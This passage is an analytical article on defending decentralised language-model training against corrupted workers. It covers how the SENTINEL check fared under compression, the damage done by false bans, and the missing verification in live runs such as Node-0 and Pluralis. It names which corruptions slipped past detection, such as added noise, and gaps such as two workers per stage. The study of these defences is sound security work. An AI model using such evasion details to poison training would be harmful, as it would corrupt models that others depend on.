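A network that tolerates 90 percent compression may not tolerate a worker that falsifies 90 percent of its values. With compression, the values that arrive are correct or nearly so, and the model can adapt to the same scheme from the first step. A corrupted worker can start sending meaningless values at any time.

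### What happens to false values on a compressed link?

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested corruption with 96 percent compression, on the simulated grid and with three of eight workers corrupt at each open stage. The sender removes a fixed part e, which depends only on the tokens and their positions, and multiplies the rest by a narrow matrix U. The receiver reverses this:

- compressed message: c = (h − e)U
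- recovered activation: h′ = cUᵀ + e

Each token's activation has 1,024 values, and c has about 41. The corrupted workers falsified the compressed message.

SENTINEL caught every worker that sent zeros, ones, random values or stale values. It missed every worker that added random noise to activations, and that run ended at a loss of 4.32 nats, against about 4.25 in the best runs. The gap may overstate the harm from missing these workers, because the run in which workers sent random values as activations ended at 4.30 even though SENTINEL caught them all. In another run, it missed a quarter of the workers that added a constant to activations, and the loss was still 4.25.

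Compression itself may explain why the noise was hard to detect. If the columns of U are perpendicular and of length one, compression preserves the length of h − e but uses 25 times fewer values, so each value is about five times as large. Noise of a fixed size per value would then be about a fifth as strong relative to the signal as on an uncompressed link.

The fixed part e could also limit the harm. If a corrupted worker sends zeros for c but leaves the token numbers in the message intact, the receiver still gets e, which identifies every token and its position, whereas zeros on an uncompressed link erase everything. Compression might therefore make some corruptions much less destructive, but Dolatabadi and colleagues report no losses for undefended runs of this version of the model, so their results can't confirm it.

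They call the compression lossless because the link loses no information, but compression may still limit how well the model learns. Their clean mixture-of-experts models ended at 3.39 and 3.63 nats on the same text, with a quarter of the batch size and no compression. The comparison is weak because the architectures and learning rates differ, and the tokenizers may too. But the gap between these models and the compressed runs is at least 0.6 nats, much larger than any difference among the compressed runs, so a clean compressed run would have been valuable.

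### Can a poor check do harm?

A defence can also damage training by banning honest workers. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a version of SENTINEL that compared each message with the average from a single step instead of a running average. It caught every worker that sent stale activations, but only 23 percent of its bans were correct, and the final loss was 6.25 nats, compared with 3.83 for the full version.

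These percentages are consistent with 24 corrupted workers, the usual number in the main experiments, and 104 bans. The 13 open stages have exactly 104 workers, so this version may have banned all of them.

Even so, the check did better than no defence, which ended at 7.68 nats with the same kind of corruption. The check caught all the corrupted workers, so false alarms probably caused most of the remaining damage, though some could have happened before the bans. Running the same check with no attackers would separate the two.

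The table compares this run with three others in which many bans were wrong. The last column gives the change in final loss relative to a clean run, in nats.

| Check | Corruption | Corrupted workers caught | Correct bans | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SENTINEL, 0.6B model | 10% of activation signs flipped | 100% | 51% | +0.01 |
| Full SENTINEL, 1.2B model | stale activations | 100% | 38% | +0.05 |
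| Only one of the four distances (sliced Wasserstein) | mixed | 94% | 40% | +2.5 |
| No running average | stale activations | 100% | 23% | +2.4 |

Wrong bans alone don't ruin a run. In the second row, more than 60 percent of the bans hit honest workers, but the loss rose by only 0.05 nats. The third run had a similar share of wrong bans and ended much worse, possibly because a few attackers went undetected.

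Random routing could make false alarms more common. If a trainer misses a corrupted worker, the false values enter its running average, and honest workers then look abnormal. In a fixed grid, this mistake can at worst spread along one route, but with random routing every trainer eventually uses the same corrupted worker, so they could all mistake the honest workers at that stage for corrupted ones. This didn't happen in the experiment on 128 machines, where every ban was correct.

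### What have live runs recorded?

Node-0 trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model for more than three weeks with 303 active participants. Its only verification was what Snewin calls a weak check of the participants' code. Snewin names random gradients as a risk, because they take less work to produce than real ones, but reports no case of anyone sending them. The loss fell to 2.75 nats and tracked that of a centralised baseline.

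Agora has similar protection. It verifies the software package when a worker joins, and a worker shuts itself down if its gradients contain invalid values. Neither measure checks whether ordinary-looking numbers are correct. As of May 2026, Pluralis' *Overview* listed defence against adversarial peers as "not yet implemented". Even so, Pluralis-8B's loss stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

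These curves make it very unlikely that either run suffered a lasting collapse. They don't rule out mild corruption, since the false gradients that SENTINEL missed raised the loss by only 0.07 to 0.2 nats. A gap that small between a live run and its reference could equally come from compression, stale weights or failed averaging. To tell these causes apart, someone would have to recompute a random sample of the workers' messages and publish how many were wrong.

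IOTA would be an especially interesting network in which to measure corruption rates during live use, because it pays its participants and so gives them a reason to fake work. Quinque and colleagues described the network at its launch and reported only preliminary experiments and simulations, with no corruption rates from live use.

Agora's design also no longer matches the one in the cloud experiment, where SENTINEL ran inside trainers that saw every message. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the Pluralis-13B run of September 2026 replaced centralised trainers with direct routing between workers. The undefended results should still be relevant, because false values reach the next stage in both designs. The defended results are harder to apply, since the new design has no trusted process between the stages. The example configuration in Pluralis' current documentation has only two workers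 per stage, so a single corrupted worker would break SENTINEL's requirement that fewer than half be corrupt.
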